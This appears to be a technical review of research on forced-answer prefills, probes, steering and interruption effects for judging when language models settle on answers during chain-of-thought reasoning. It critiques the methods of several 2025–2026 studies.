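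Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so a "no" that does not follow from the reasoning could result from steering that one word. A larger problem is that the steering began after the colon, so it never changed the early state from which the researchers had taken the direction. The experiment shows that adding the direction later can influence an answer, but not that the early state determined the answer in an ordinary run. A more direct test would change the activations only at the colon and then let the model write without further steering.

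Steering has worked less well elsewhere. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The AUC was above 0.9 for the anachronism questions and considerably lower for the other three tasks, and steering had a negligible effect compared with the control on all four. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports a similar result for carries in long addition. Probes could read from the activations whether a column received a carry, but pushing along the probes' directions did not reliably change it. Copying activations from a similar problem with the opposite carry never produced the expected sum in 64 attempts. These failures show that a researcher can find readable information in the activations without being able to control the output through it. They don't prove that the activations have no effect, because the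 interventions may have targeted the wrong place.

### Dating a stable preference

Whether an answer is settled depends on what happens later in the trace. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, propose a way to date the moment. They fix a set of possible answers in advance, and for each answer a set of wordings, such as "Verdict: yes". At every token before the answer appears, they calculate how likely the model is to continue with each wording, add up the wordings of each answer, and compare the totals. For a yes-or-no question, the result is a single number:

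$$\delta_t = \ln \frac{\sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid \text{text up to } t)}{\sum_{y \in N} p(y \mid \text{text up to } t)}$$

Here $Y$ and $N$ are the wordings of "yes" and "no", and $p(y \mid \text{text up to } t)$ is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in wording $y$. A positive $\delta_t$ favours "yes" and a negative one favours "no".

The commitment time is the first token $t$ at which the size of $\delta_t$ is at least a threshold $\gamma$ and from which $\delta$ favours the model's final answer until that answer appears. The main experiments use $\gamma = 2$, which corresponds to a probability of 88% for the favoured answer when only the two answers are considered. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the point where the answer appears.

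Suppose that at the fourth token of a reply, the model gives "Verdict: yes" a probability of 3%, "Verdict: Yes" 1%, "Verdict: no" 0.4% and "Verdict: No" 0.1%. The totals are 4% for "yes" and 0.5% for "no", so $\delta_4 = \ln 8 \approx 2.1$. Suppose also that the values of $\delta$ over the first six tokens are −2.5, −2.2, 0.8, 2.1, 3.0 and 4.2, and that the model writes its answer, "yes", at the seventh. The preference is for "yes" from the third token onwards, but 0.8 is below the threshold, so the commitment time is the fourth token and the lead is three tokens.

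This calculation is closely related to a forced answer. If each answer has only one wording and both begin with "Verdict:", the probability of "Verdict:" cancels out of the ratio, leaving the preference between "yes" and "no" after the prefill "Verdict:". So $\delta$ measures which answer is available at each token, and the ban on later changes works like the last-switch rule with a minimum margin added. $\delta$ also depends on the chosen wordings. When Zhang and colleagues scored the bare words "yes" and "no" instead, the favoured answer changed at about 11% of the points they checked in one version of the task.

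The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the parity ("even" or "odd") and the verdict. Across four versions of the task, the lead averaged 17 to 31 tokens, and the verdict came after about 37 to 54 tokens. In a rerun with stricter formatting, the lead averaged only 3.5 to 4.7 tokens on the parity questions and 13.7 on a version that compared two sums.

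A positive lead here does not mean that the model had settled its answer before the reasoning. The lead is measured up to the verdict, which comes after the line that states the parity. Once the model has written "parity = even", the verdict follows roughly three or four tokens later. The short leads are what one would expect if the model worked out the answer in the text and then wrote a few more words before giving it. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the text after the commitment time is unfaithful or has no effect.

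The commitment time is also known only in hindsight. To test whether an observer could detect it as it happened, the researchers tried a rule that stopped at the first strong preference that agreed with the last few tokens. On the parity questions, it usually stopped almost at once, and the favoured answer matched the final one only 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. The model's strong early preference was therefore not settled. Rules tuned on other traces did much better. On the parity questions, they correctly predicted at least 96% of the final answers, but only once the reply was at least 65% complete. On the comparison questions, the tuned rule correctly predicted 89%.

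A settled answer can be wrong. In the main run, the model answered 84% of the comparison questions correctly, and eight of its ten wrong answers also met the definition of commitment, on average 19 tokens before the verdict.

Meeting this definition shows only that the answer was stable along the one trace the model wrote, which limits any claim about what the model would have done. Zhang and colleagues always had the model write its most likely next token. As they point out, restarting such a trace from any point reproduces the same ending, so a restart cannot show whether the answer was settled. Their measure avoids this problem by tracking probabilities, but finding out whether other continuations would have ended differently requires sampling them.

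Jo describes a case in which the early leaning may have been the opposite of the final answer. Qwen3-8B was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but Qwen recommended walking in 194 of the 204 runs where it made a recommendation. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to predict what Qwen was about to recommend. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 runs that ended in walking and for 5 of 6 that ended in driving. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time.

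Jo interprets walking as the model's default, which long reasoning occasionally overrides, but this interpretation rests on six runs. The timing is also puzzling, because the oracle still output "walk" immediately before the model recommended driving, when any switch to driving should already have happened. Jo found that words near the reading point did not fully explain the result, but the oracle could still have picked up something other than the coming answer. The oracle was also very sensitive to its own prompt. Given activations that included the recommendation to walk, it identified the answer in 11 of 16 runs when asked "walk or drive" and in 2 of 16 when asked an open question.

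### The final answer or the coming mention

A model that weighs several candidate answers names them as it reasons. Just before it writes "Venus", its activations must contain whatever makes "Venus" the next word. A probe that seems to read the final answer at that point might therefore be reading the upcoming mention instead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separates the two by looking at points where the upcoming mention differs from the final answer.

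Their main task, DecisionDepth, is a set of artificial problems in which a model applies rules to choose among several candidates. In correct traces, they found the first place where the model named a wrong candidate before it had named the right one. From the activations at the token just before that name, they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the name that came next and the other to predict the final answer.

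For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the coming mention was correct 96.6% of the time, against a chance rate of 23.4%. The probe for the final answer was correct 22.1% of the time, against a chance rate of 18.6%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 86.7% for the coming mention and 24.0% for the final answer. On a set of public logic puzzles, Qwen3.5-4B's figures were 70.5% and 16.6%, though some of the points probed came after the model had named the right answer.

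In the DecisionDepth traces, the final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. It fell back to 39% two tokens after.

A weak probe could produce the same result by missing a signal that is there. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the activations and retrained the probe. For Qwen3.5-4B, adding the signal at a tenth of full strength raised the probe's accuracy from 22.1% to 31.7%. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of that form, but it might miss an answer that the model represents in some other way.

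In an exploratory test, the researchers also replaced the activations from just before the model named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The next name switched to the second candidate 70% of the time, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. In this test, what the model was about to write was largely independent of its final answer.

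The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on, using MMLU exam questions and a probe that could draw on the whole trace so far. At points where the next letter mentioned was not the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter beat it by 23. The final answer was readable before the model had mentioned any letter. On questions that the model got wrong, the final-answer probe usually predicted the model's wrong answer rather than the correct one, so it was not simply solving the questions. An exploratory run with Qwen3.5-4B suggested the same pattern, although one of the two layers probed gave unreliable results.

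Han and colleagues can't say what causes the reversal, because the task, the probe, the choice of points and the use of reasoning all changed together. They tried to run both tasks under one protocol, but the probes for the coming mention did not train properly on DecisionDepth. The MMLU result makes it less likely that Boppana and colleagues' probes, which they used on similar exam questions, were detecting only coming mentions. Cox and colleagues' probe also seems less likely to have this problem, because it reads a point where the worked examples lead the model to start with facts about the question rather than an answer.

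At the end of an answer prefix such as "The best answer is (", the model is about to output the forced answer, so its activations must contain that answer whether the model settled on it long ago or has only just computed it. Agreement between a probe at that position and the forced answer is therefore not independent evidence of an earlier decision.

### From a matching answer to decorative reasoning

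Some readers of these experiments go from "the forced answer equals the final answer" to "the reasoning was decoration". That inference needs four premises:

1. The forced answer shows what the model favoured at the cut, and is not a product of chance or of the answer prefix.
2. The answer was settled at the cut.
3. The early state produced the final answer without relying on the later text.
4. The later text did no other useful work, such as checking.

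The evidence that a forced answer is the model's own is strongest on recall questions, where Boppana and colleagues' probes predicted the final letter about as early as forced answers did. Gemma 2 9B's results on sport questions weaken the claim, because the model did worse after the ellipsis than it could do without reasoning. Han and colleagues' results on DecisionDepth also weaken it, because a probe can be used to check a forced answer only if the probe isn't detecting the next word.

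Scalena and colleagues found sharp transitions well before the end of many traces, which gives some support to the claim that the answer was settled at the cut. But the coin-toss result on parity questions is a reason not to assume this from one early answer, however strong the preference. The addition problems in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* are another reason, because forced answers got worse partway through the working. In such a trace, the first forced answer can match the final one even though the preference was unstable in between.

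Cox and colleagues' steering is the best evidence that something like the early state can produce the final answer, though it has the gaps already described. In another experiment in the same paper, similar to Lanham and colleagues' test with inserted mistakes, the researchers made small edits to a model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer, and then let the model finish. On the anachronism questions, where the probes were nearly perfect and removing the reasoning changed few answers, the edits changed between 52% and 78% of the answers. On the questions about social acceptability, they changed between 10% and 38%. This shows that the written reasoning could affect the answer, but not that the answer was unsettled in an ordinary run, because the model would not normally have written the edited reasoning.

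The hardest premise to establish by deleting text is that the text had no other effect. In the addition study, the researcher blocked a model's access to the line in which it used a carry. This changed the relevant digit hardly more often than blocking a random line, apparently because the previous line also contained the carry. Blocking both lines changed the digit more often than blocking a random pair, at least in the fully trained version of the model, though it also disrupted other digits. A test that removed one line at a time would have classed each line as unnecessary. Two earlier versions of the model were also more accurate with the fully trained model's traces than with their own.

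Checking is easy to miss for a related reason. If a model adds a column twice and gets the same digit both times, an answer forced before the second addition will match the final answer, even though the second addition would have mattered if the first had been wrong.

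## What stopping the model changes

Forcing an answer requires cutting the model's reasoning short, and this can change the answer regardless of which words are inserted. For comparison, the experimenter can use free continuation, letting the model go on from the same point with no inserted words until it answers by itself. The interruption effect is the difference between the forced answers and the answers from free continuation.

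Suppose a researcher cuts 100 traces, one per question, a tenth of the way through. Free continuations get 90 of the questions right and forced answers get 35 right, so the interruption effect is 55 percentage points. Perhaps the model hadn't worked out most of the answers yet, and the free continuations did better because they included the rest of the reasoning. Or perhaps it already had the answers, and the sudden stop kept it from giving them. If $F$ is the share of questions that free continuations get right, $S$ the share that forced answers get right, and $K$ the share that the model had already worked out at the cut, then

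$$F - S = (F - K) + (K - S)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the reasoning that was still to come, and the second is the harm done by the cut. If $K$ is 40%, the missing reasoning accounts for 50 points and the harm for 5. If $K$ is 85%, the missing reasoning accounts for 5 points and the harm for 50. $F$ and $S$ are the same in both cases, so the researcher can't tell which case she is in by comparing them.

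Nobody can observe $K$ directly, but a probe gives a rough estimate. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, the probes and forced answers matched closely on two large models, which suggests that the cut did little harm there. The mismatch on their smaller models may be a sign that the cut did harm.

### The detection–extraction gap

In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) report large interruption effects in five model configurations: Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with thinking mode on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B. They used 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500), the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond and, for the Qwen models only, 164 programming problems (HumanEval). At every tenth of a trace's length, they sampled eight free continuations and also forced an answer with the prefix `Therefore, the final answer is \boxed{`.

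An answer counts as recoverable from the earliest cut at which at least six of the eight continuations are right, or seven when thinking is off. By this rule, the share of reasoning tokens that come after the answer is recoverable is 52–75% for mathematics, 61–67% for science and 85–88% for programming. The earliest cut is at 10%, so no value could exceed 90%. The programming values are close to that limit, so most of the programs that a model could write at all were recoverable almost immediately.

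Wang and Zhu call this point commitment, but the continuations don't have to stay correct afterwards, as strict commitment would require. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, the share of correct continuations on the mathematics problems fell from 81% at the halfway point to 68% at the last cut. Estimates from eight samples are also noisy. Wang and Zhu say the estimate will be within 25 points of the true rate at least 91% of the time, but the formula they cite guarantees only 26%.

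The contrast with forced answers is greatest at the first cut, after 10% of the trace:

| Model | Mathematics: free / forced | Science: free / forced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 70% / 25% | 64% / 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 74% / 21% | 60% / 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 75% / 34% | 73% / 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 76% / 29% | 65% / 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 22% | 82% / 19% |

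The free figures are less certain than they look. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, different parts of the paper give 70%, 75% and 82% for the same cut. The forced figure is always 34%, so the gap is large whichever free figure is right.

According to the paper's summary, forced answers fail on 42% of the cases where free continuations succeed. This figure seems to use the wrong denominator, because the 208 such failures reported for Qwen3-32B with thinking on are 42% of all 500 problems. If free continuations succeeded on 70% of the problems, forced answers failed on about 59% of those.

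Wang and Zhu explain the gap as a distribution shift. On their account, the partial trace already contains the answer in some form, but the inserted words move the model away from the text it would naturally have written, and it then outputs whatever looks most like an answer. They support this with an inequality:

$$P_{\text{free}}(a^*) - P_{\text{forced}}(a^*) \le d_{\text{TV}}$$

Here $a^*$ is the correct answer, and $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Getting the right answer is one such event, so the inequality holds by definition for any two distributions, whatever made them differ, and it doesn't explain the gap. The gap also shrinks as the trace is cut later, from 54 points after 10% of the trace to 9 at the halfway point and 5 after 70%. Distribution shift would explain this,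 but so would the simpler explanation that later cuts remove less of the reasoning.

Some of the failures seem to come from unfinished reasoning. One problem defines $f(x) = 2^x$ and asks for the square root of $f(f(f(f(1))))$, which is 256. The forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four steps. Wang and Zhu place 30% of all failures in this category and say that the model had begun the right computation but not completed it. If so, the model had not yet reached an answer. Another 59% were outputs of only one or two characters, which are hard to interpret.

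Other failures look more like harm from stopping the model. When asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, the model gave 50 instead of −50, and it still gave 50 when forced to answer after 80% of the trace.

GPT-OSS-120B scored 19% on the science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) forced the same model to answer the same questions with no reasoning, and it got 42% right. They closed the reasoning and opened the final answer in the model's own format, whereas Wang and Zhu inserted their sentence straight after the partial trace. A tenth of a trace is unlikely to have made the model that much worse at science, so the way Wang and Zhu stopped it probably lowered its score by 20 points or more.

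### Solving the problem afresh

A model left to continue from a partial trace can write thousands of tokens of new reasoning. If it then gets the right answer, it may have worked that answer out in the new tokens, and the partial trace may have contributed nothing.

Wang and Zhu's own measurements support this objection. When they cut Qwen3-32B's mathematics traces after 10%, the continuations averaged 2,276 tokens, while the original traces had 2,163 tokens left. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B's continuations averaged 6,368 tokens, while the original traces had 5,949 left. The models did about as much reasoning as they would have without the cut, although a model that already had the answer could have stopped much sooner.

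On a sample of 50 mathematics problems, free continuations from the first 2% of the trace, roughly 60 tokens, were right about 90% of the time. Wang and Zhu take this as a sign that the answer is available even earlier than their main results suggest, but 60 tokens is barely enough to restate the problem. When they replaced 30% of the tokens in some partial traces with random ones, accuracy at the 10% cut fell by only 2.8 points. They conclude that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but the result is equally consistent with the model ignoring the damaged text and solving the problem from the question.

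The direct test is to compare continuations with attempts from scratch. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, a majority vote over eight attempts from scratch was right on 87.6% of the mathematics problems the model could solve, while continuations from the 10% cut scored 89.0%. On the science questions, attempts from scratch scored 71.5% and continuations from the 10% cut scored 73.4%. The first tenth of the trace therefore added one or two percentage points. Continuing from the halfway point instead raised the science score to 77.3%.

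Elsewhere the paper reports much lower scores for attempts from scratch, 71.8% on mathematics and 53.0% on science, and concludes that the partial trace matters a great deal. These scores are hard to believe, even though they include problems the model can't solve. They come from a majority vote over eight attempts, which shouldn't do far worse than a single complete attempt, and the same model scored 82% on mathematics and 81% on science with just one.

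The claim that 52% to 88% of the reasoning comes after the answer becomes recoverable therefore mostly reflects how reliably these models solve these problems. It doesn't show that they knew the answer at the cut. The calculation also excludes any problem that the model failed in all four of its complete attempts, so the model is even more likely to solve the remaining problems from scratch.

Free continuations show better whether an answer is settled. Wang and Zhu compared the eight continuations with each other on a smaller set of problems. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, pairs of continuations from the 10% cut agreed 98.8% of the time. On science questions that Qwen3-8B could solve, pairs agreed 60.5% of the time at the 10% cut and 71.2% at the halfway point, which means many of those answers were still open.

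Even perfect agreement among continuations from a partial trace doesn't show that the trace settled the answer, because attempts from scratch might agree just as often. The informative questions are those where attempts from scratch agree less often. If eight attempts from scratch give B four times and C four times, while all eight continuations from a partial trace give B, then something in that trace has made the model more likely to answer B.

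### Reasoning that resumes after the stop

Inserting a closing thinking tag doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the tag partway through the traces of four reasoning models and let the models write their answers freely. In some runs, the model kept reasoning where its answer should have been and later wrote a second closing tag.

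Two existing methods for saving tokens, DEER and DynaSoR, determined where to cut. DEER stops when confidence in a trial answer is high enough, and DynaSoR stops when successive trial answers agree. Averaged over five benchmarks, a second tag appeared in 1% to 3% of runs with Qwen3-14B and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It appeared in 16% (DEER) and 28% (DynaSoR) of runs with a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, and in 34% (DEER) and 23% (DynaSoR) with QwQ-32B. Both methods cut where the model's answer already seems settled, so cuts at arbitrary points might produce more second tags.

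The model resumed reasoning more often when the cut removed more of its trace. When the larger distilled model worked on mathematics with DEER, the rate of resuming was low if the cut removed less than a fifth of the trace, and about 40% if it removed more than nine-tenths. When the model closed its reasoning on its own, a second tag never appeared.

The resumed text could be long. In the affected mathematics runs, the models wrote a median of 836 tokens before the second tag and 405 after it. On problems from the AIME 2024 competition, the median before the second tag was 4,674 tokens, with 22 uses of "Wait", which these models typically write when they reconsider something. After the second tag, the median number of "Wait"s was zero on every benchmark.

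This reasoning affected the answers. Koh and colleagues suppressed the reasoning by increasing the weight the model gave to the inserted tag while it wrote its answer. Among the 99 affected mathematics runs, the share with a second tag fell to 19%, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. In the 401 unaffected runs, the same change raised accuracy slightly, from 86.3% to 89.5%, so the intervention itself doesn't seem to have caused the drop. At least part of the interruption effect in the affected runs therefore came from reasoning that the model still needed to do.

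If an experimenter closes the tag, waits for an answer and records it as the model's answer at the cut, she may miss that the model reasoned for thousands more tokens first. She can look for a second closing tag, but its absence doesn't prove that the model answered at once. In AIME runs without one, the text after the inserted tag was still about 2,400 tokens long, though some of it may have been a written-out solution. It is safer to count the tokens between the cut and the answer.

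Reading a single token, as Boppana and colleagues did, leaves no room for more reasoning, though the letter may still be a guess.

### What the partial trace contributes

Forced answers are usually more accurate when the reasoning is cut off later. The model may be using helpful reasoning in the partial trace, or it may merely answer better after a longer text or one that looks like reasoning. Ballon and colleagues tested these possibilities with three Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions with up to ten options each.

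They forced an answer after every tenth of each trace and read the probabilities of the option letters. They then replaced the partial trace with one of three controls of the same length:

- random tokens, to test the effect of length
- part of the model's trace for a different question, to test the effect of text in the form of reasoning
- the original tokens in random order, to test the effect of the particular words

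With the complete trace, accuracy on MMLU-Pro changed as follows from its level without reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | Original trace | Random tokens | Another question's trace | Shuffled trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.4% | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4% | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | +32.1 | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
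| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.4% | +33.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

Length made almost no difference, and reasoning about another question made the answers worse. Shuffled traces kept between 23% and 33% of the gain, so the rest depended on word order. On GPQA-Diamond, the original traces again led to much better answers than all three controls.

The gain comes from the trace's content, but that content includes any statement of the answer. A complete trace often ends with a sentence such as "the answer is D", and a model can copy the letter without following the argument. Even in a shuffled trace, D may appear more often than the other options. So the controls show that the forced answer depends on the trace's question-specific content, but they don't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the stated answer.

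The complete trace is also the only point where an experimenter can measure the harm done by a forced stop separately from the effect of missing reasoning. No reasoning is left, so any difference between the forced answer and the model's own answer must come from how the experimenter obtained the forced one. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) made this check in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* for Qwen3-14B and both GPT-OSS models, and the two answers matched in 98.3% to 100% of cases.

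Qwen3-8B would have failed this test. In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, its forced answers became less accurate over the last tenth of the trace. They attributed the drop to the 27% of traces that used the `\boxed{}` format. After these, the model often put much of its probability on tokens other than the bare letters, and its most likely letter was usually A. On MMLU-Pro, it chose A 68% of the time after boxed traces and 11% of the time after the others, and its accuracy was 34% after boxed traces and 72% after the others. Someone who looked only at the forced answers might have concluded that the last tenth of the reasoning had misled the model.

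### Continuing from a wrong partial trace

Ballon and colleagues also gave one model's partial trace to another, usually stronger, model. They chose cuts where the first model's forced answer was wrong. The second model either answered at once or continued the reasoning before answering.

When GPT-OSS-120B received partial traces from GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU-Pro, it got 18% of the questions right if it had to answer at once and 61% if it could continue. It repeated the smaller model's wrong answer 51% of the time when answering at once and 24% of the time after continuing. Across all pairs of models and both benchmarks, accuracy was 15–30% when the model had to answer at once and 37–62% when it could continue freely.

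Ballon and colleagues call the repeated wrong answers anchoring. Some would probably have occurred without the partial trace, because models tend to choose the same wrong options. On MMLU-Pro, immediate answers repeated the first model's mistake 28–42% of the time after a fifth of the trace and 57–75% after four-fifths. We would expect this increase if the trace were steering the second model toward the first model's answer, but the questions that the first model still gets wrong late in its trace are also harder.

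A partial trace also counted as wrong if the first model's forced answer at the cut was wrong, even if that model would have reached the right answer if it had continued. Part of the improvement from continuing may therefore come from finishing incomplete reasoning rather than correcting a mistake.

The effect is much smaller when a model continues its own reasoning. Carlon and colleagues took Qwen3-14B traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them at several points and gave the partial traces back to the same model. Immediate answers were right 20–30% of the time, depending on the cut and the benchmark, and answers after a long continuation were right 27–38% of the time. Between 36% and 56% of the continuations still ended in the original wrong answer. This suggests that a model allowed to continue sometimes corrects its own mistake, but far less often than a stronger model corrects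 another model's. The same-model test is more relevant to ordinary forced-answer experiments, which also use the model's own trace.

### Stopping sooner and knowing sooner

The interruption effect also causes a problem when a researcher compares two conditions. Suppose she adds an instruction to be brief, forces answers after 512 tokens and finds that accuracy has improved. The instruction may have helped the model work out the answer sooner, or more runs may have finished before the cutoff, so that she interrupted fewer of them.

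Carlon and colleagues separate these by comparing paired runs on the same question at the same number of reasoning tokens, which they call a matched horizon. If a run has already finished, they keep its own answer, and otherwise they force one. They then split the pairs by which runs had finished.

In the main test of this kind, Qwen3-14B answered 500 MMLU-Pro questions eight times each, with and without an instruction to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly. At 512 tokens, the instruction raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%, a gain of 3.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 5.6). The share of runs that had finished rose from 20% to 36%.

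The instruction was still in the prompt when the model gave its forced answers, so it could have affected those directly. The researchers therefore ran the test again with the same reasoning but without the instruction at the moment of answering, and the gain was 3.1 points. The gains break down as follows, in percentage points:

| State of the pair at 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Part of the 3.8-point gain | Part of the 3.1-point gain |
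|---|---|---|---|
| Neither run finished | 61.9% | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Only the concise run finished | 17.8% | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Only the ordinary run finished | 1.7% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Both runs finished | 18.7% | −0.1 | −0.1 |

About half of the 3.1-point gain comes from pairs in which neither run had finished. In those pairs, the concise runs' forced answers were 2.7 points more accurate (interval 0.6 to 5.0). The concise runs may have worked through the problem faster, or they may only have named a provisional answer sooner, which the forced answer then repeated. By 2,048 tokens the overall gain had fallen to 1.0 point, with an interval that included zero.

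A shorter trace doesn't necessarily mean the model knew the answer sooner. A different instruction, which announced a token limit, shortened Qwen3-14B's traces by 12–17% but didn't consistently improve accuracy at matched horizons, where the change ranged from −0.9 to +2.0 points.

The cut matters most in the comparison of GPT-OSS's effort settings, which control how long the model reasons. Carlon and colleagues let the model finish at low or medium effort, then cut its high-effort trace for the same question at the same length. Answers from the completed reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. But the cut interrupted most of the high-effort runs and none of the others, so the gap doesn't show that the model knows less at high effort. At 512 tokens, where they could split the pairs as before, most of the advantage came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished.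 When both runs were still going, the differences were small and went in both directions, and none was clearly different from zero.

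## Whether the inserted words are neutral

Two experimenters can cut the same trace at the same sentence and get different forced answers because one inserts "My tentative answer is" and the other inserts "The answer is". The interruption is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the inserted words.

### Measuring the wording effect

The wording effect is the distance between the answer distributions that two prefixes give at the same point in the same trace:

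$$W = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ after the first prefix and $q_i$ is its probability after the second. Suppose a question has options A, B and C, with probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) after one prefix and (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) after the other. The absolute differences are 0.20, 0.20 and 0, which add up to 0.40. We halve this sum to get a wording effect of 0.20, because it counts the probability that moved from A to B twice, once as a decrease for A and once as an increase for B. The wording effect is the total variation distance from Wang and Zhu's inequality, applied here to two prefixes. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

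A is the top answer after both prefixes in the example, so an experimenter who recorded only the letter would see no effect. Conversely, if the probabilities are (0.41, 0.39, 0.20) after one prefix and (0.39, 0.41, 0.20) after the other, the top answer changes even though the distance is only 0.02. So it makes sense to report both the distance and the share of questions on which the top answer changes.

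The experimenter should calculate the distance between the answer distributions with and without the prefix for each question, then average those distances. If a prefix raises A's probability by 0.3 on half of the questions and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the average distribution stays the same, so comparing only the averages would miss the effect.

As with a single prefix, the result depends on which tokens she counts. Suppose B gets 90% of the letters' probability and A gets 10% after both prefixes, but the letters together get only a tenth of the total probability after one prefix and all of it after the other. The distance is 0 if she counts only the letters, but 0.90 if she adds a single category for all other tokens, because a letter is far more likely after one prefix than after the other.

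If an API hides the probabilities, the experimenter has to estimate them from repeated answers, and chance alone will produce some distance between the estimates. For a model split evenly between A and B, the share of A answers in two batches of 20 with the same prefix will differ by about 0.13 on average. The experimenter can estimate this noise by running one prefix twice.

A small difference between the results from two prefixes doesn't make either prefix neutral, since both might push the model towards A by the same amount. Ideally, we would compare the forced answers with the answer the model favours without a prefix, but nobody can observe that directly. Carlon and colleagues could compare forced answers with the model's own at the end of complete traces, but by then the model has usually stated its answer, so even a biased prefix is unlikely to change it.

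### Four ways to ask for the answer

Nobody seems to have compared these four prefixes at the same points in the same traces. The middle column of the table follows from the meaning of the words, and the last column is conjecture.

| Prefix | What it presupposes | Possible effect (untested) |
|---|---|---|
| "My tentative answer is" | The speaker already has an answer and may revise it | A smaller lead for the top answer, and a revision if the model can write on |
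| "The answer is" | There is one answer and the speaker knows it | A larger lead for the top answer |
| "Answer:" | A short answer comes next, with no hint of who gives it or how sure they are | A quick answer of the kind found in quizzes and worksheets |
| `{"answer": "` | One short piece of text will do | Little effect if the prompt asked for this format, more if it didn't |

The first two presuppositions can be false, since the model may not have an answer before it has reasoned. The word "tentative" might spread the probability more evenly across answers, because people tend to follow it with guesses. Or it might favour the answer that comes to mind first, such as 10 cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle, because a tentative answer is one that nobody has checked yet.

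Indirect evidence suggests that a prefix can distort the answer when it doesn't fit the format the model was using. In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B strongly preferred A after `\boxed{}` traces, although those traces may also have come from different kinds of question. The data field suits the studies that use it, since their prompts asked for that format, but it could work badly in the middle of an ordinary conversation.

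### Misread first tokens

The best case for prefills comes from multiple-choice testing. A common way to test a chat model is to take whichever option letter has the highest probability as the first token of its reply. This is quick, but it can misread the model in two ways. The model may be about to write a sentence that doesn't start with an option letter, such as "I believe the answer is C". Or it may be about to start with the word "A", as in "A possible answer could be C", which the test would mistake for option A.

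In 2024, Wang, Ma and colleagues reported in *"My Answer is C"* that the first-token probabilities of chat models did not match the answers the models wrote out. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested a prefill as a remedy for this mismatch in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They began the model's turn with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: " and then scored the letters as before. They ran eight chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 14 tests covering subjects such as general knowledge, reading, moral judgment and mathematics.

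| Model | Average accuracy gain | First token is a valid letter on MMLU, without / with prefill | Spread across ten wordings on Moral Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.0 | 9.5% / 99.3% | 2.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | +2.4 | 85.9% / 97.0% | 4.8 |
| Gemma-7B | +14.9 | 0% / 56.4% | 7.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +25.9 | 0% / 99.2% | 4.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | +3.4 | 65.8% / 89.9% | 3.9 |
| Ministral-8B | +1.8 | 37.1% / 55.3% | 3.1 |
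| Mistral-Nemo-12B | +3.0 | 27.6% / 61.9% | 9.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | +7.3 | 10.7% / 41.2% | 3.7 |

The gains and spreads are in percentage points. Each spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across ten prefixes on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions.

The two Gemma models show the problem most clearly. Without a prefill, they always began their replies with "The" rather than an answer letter. Gemma-2-9B's highest-scoring letter was right on only 34% of the MMLU questions without the prefill, compared with 72% with it. Llama-3.1-8B rarely began with a letter either, but its highest-scoring letter was still right 63% of the time without the prefill and 68% with it. So the letter probabilities can contain a good deal of information even when the model isn't about to write a letter, though how much varies between models.

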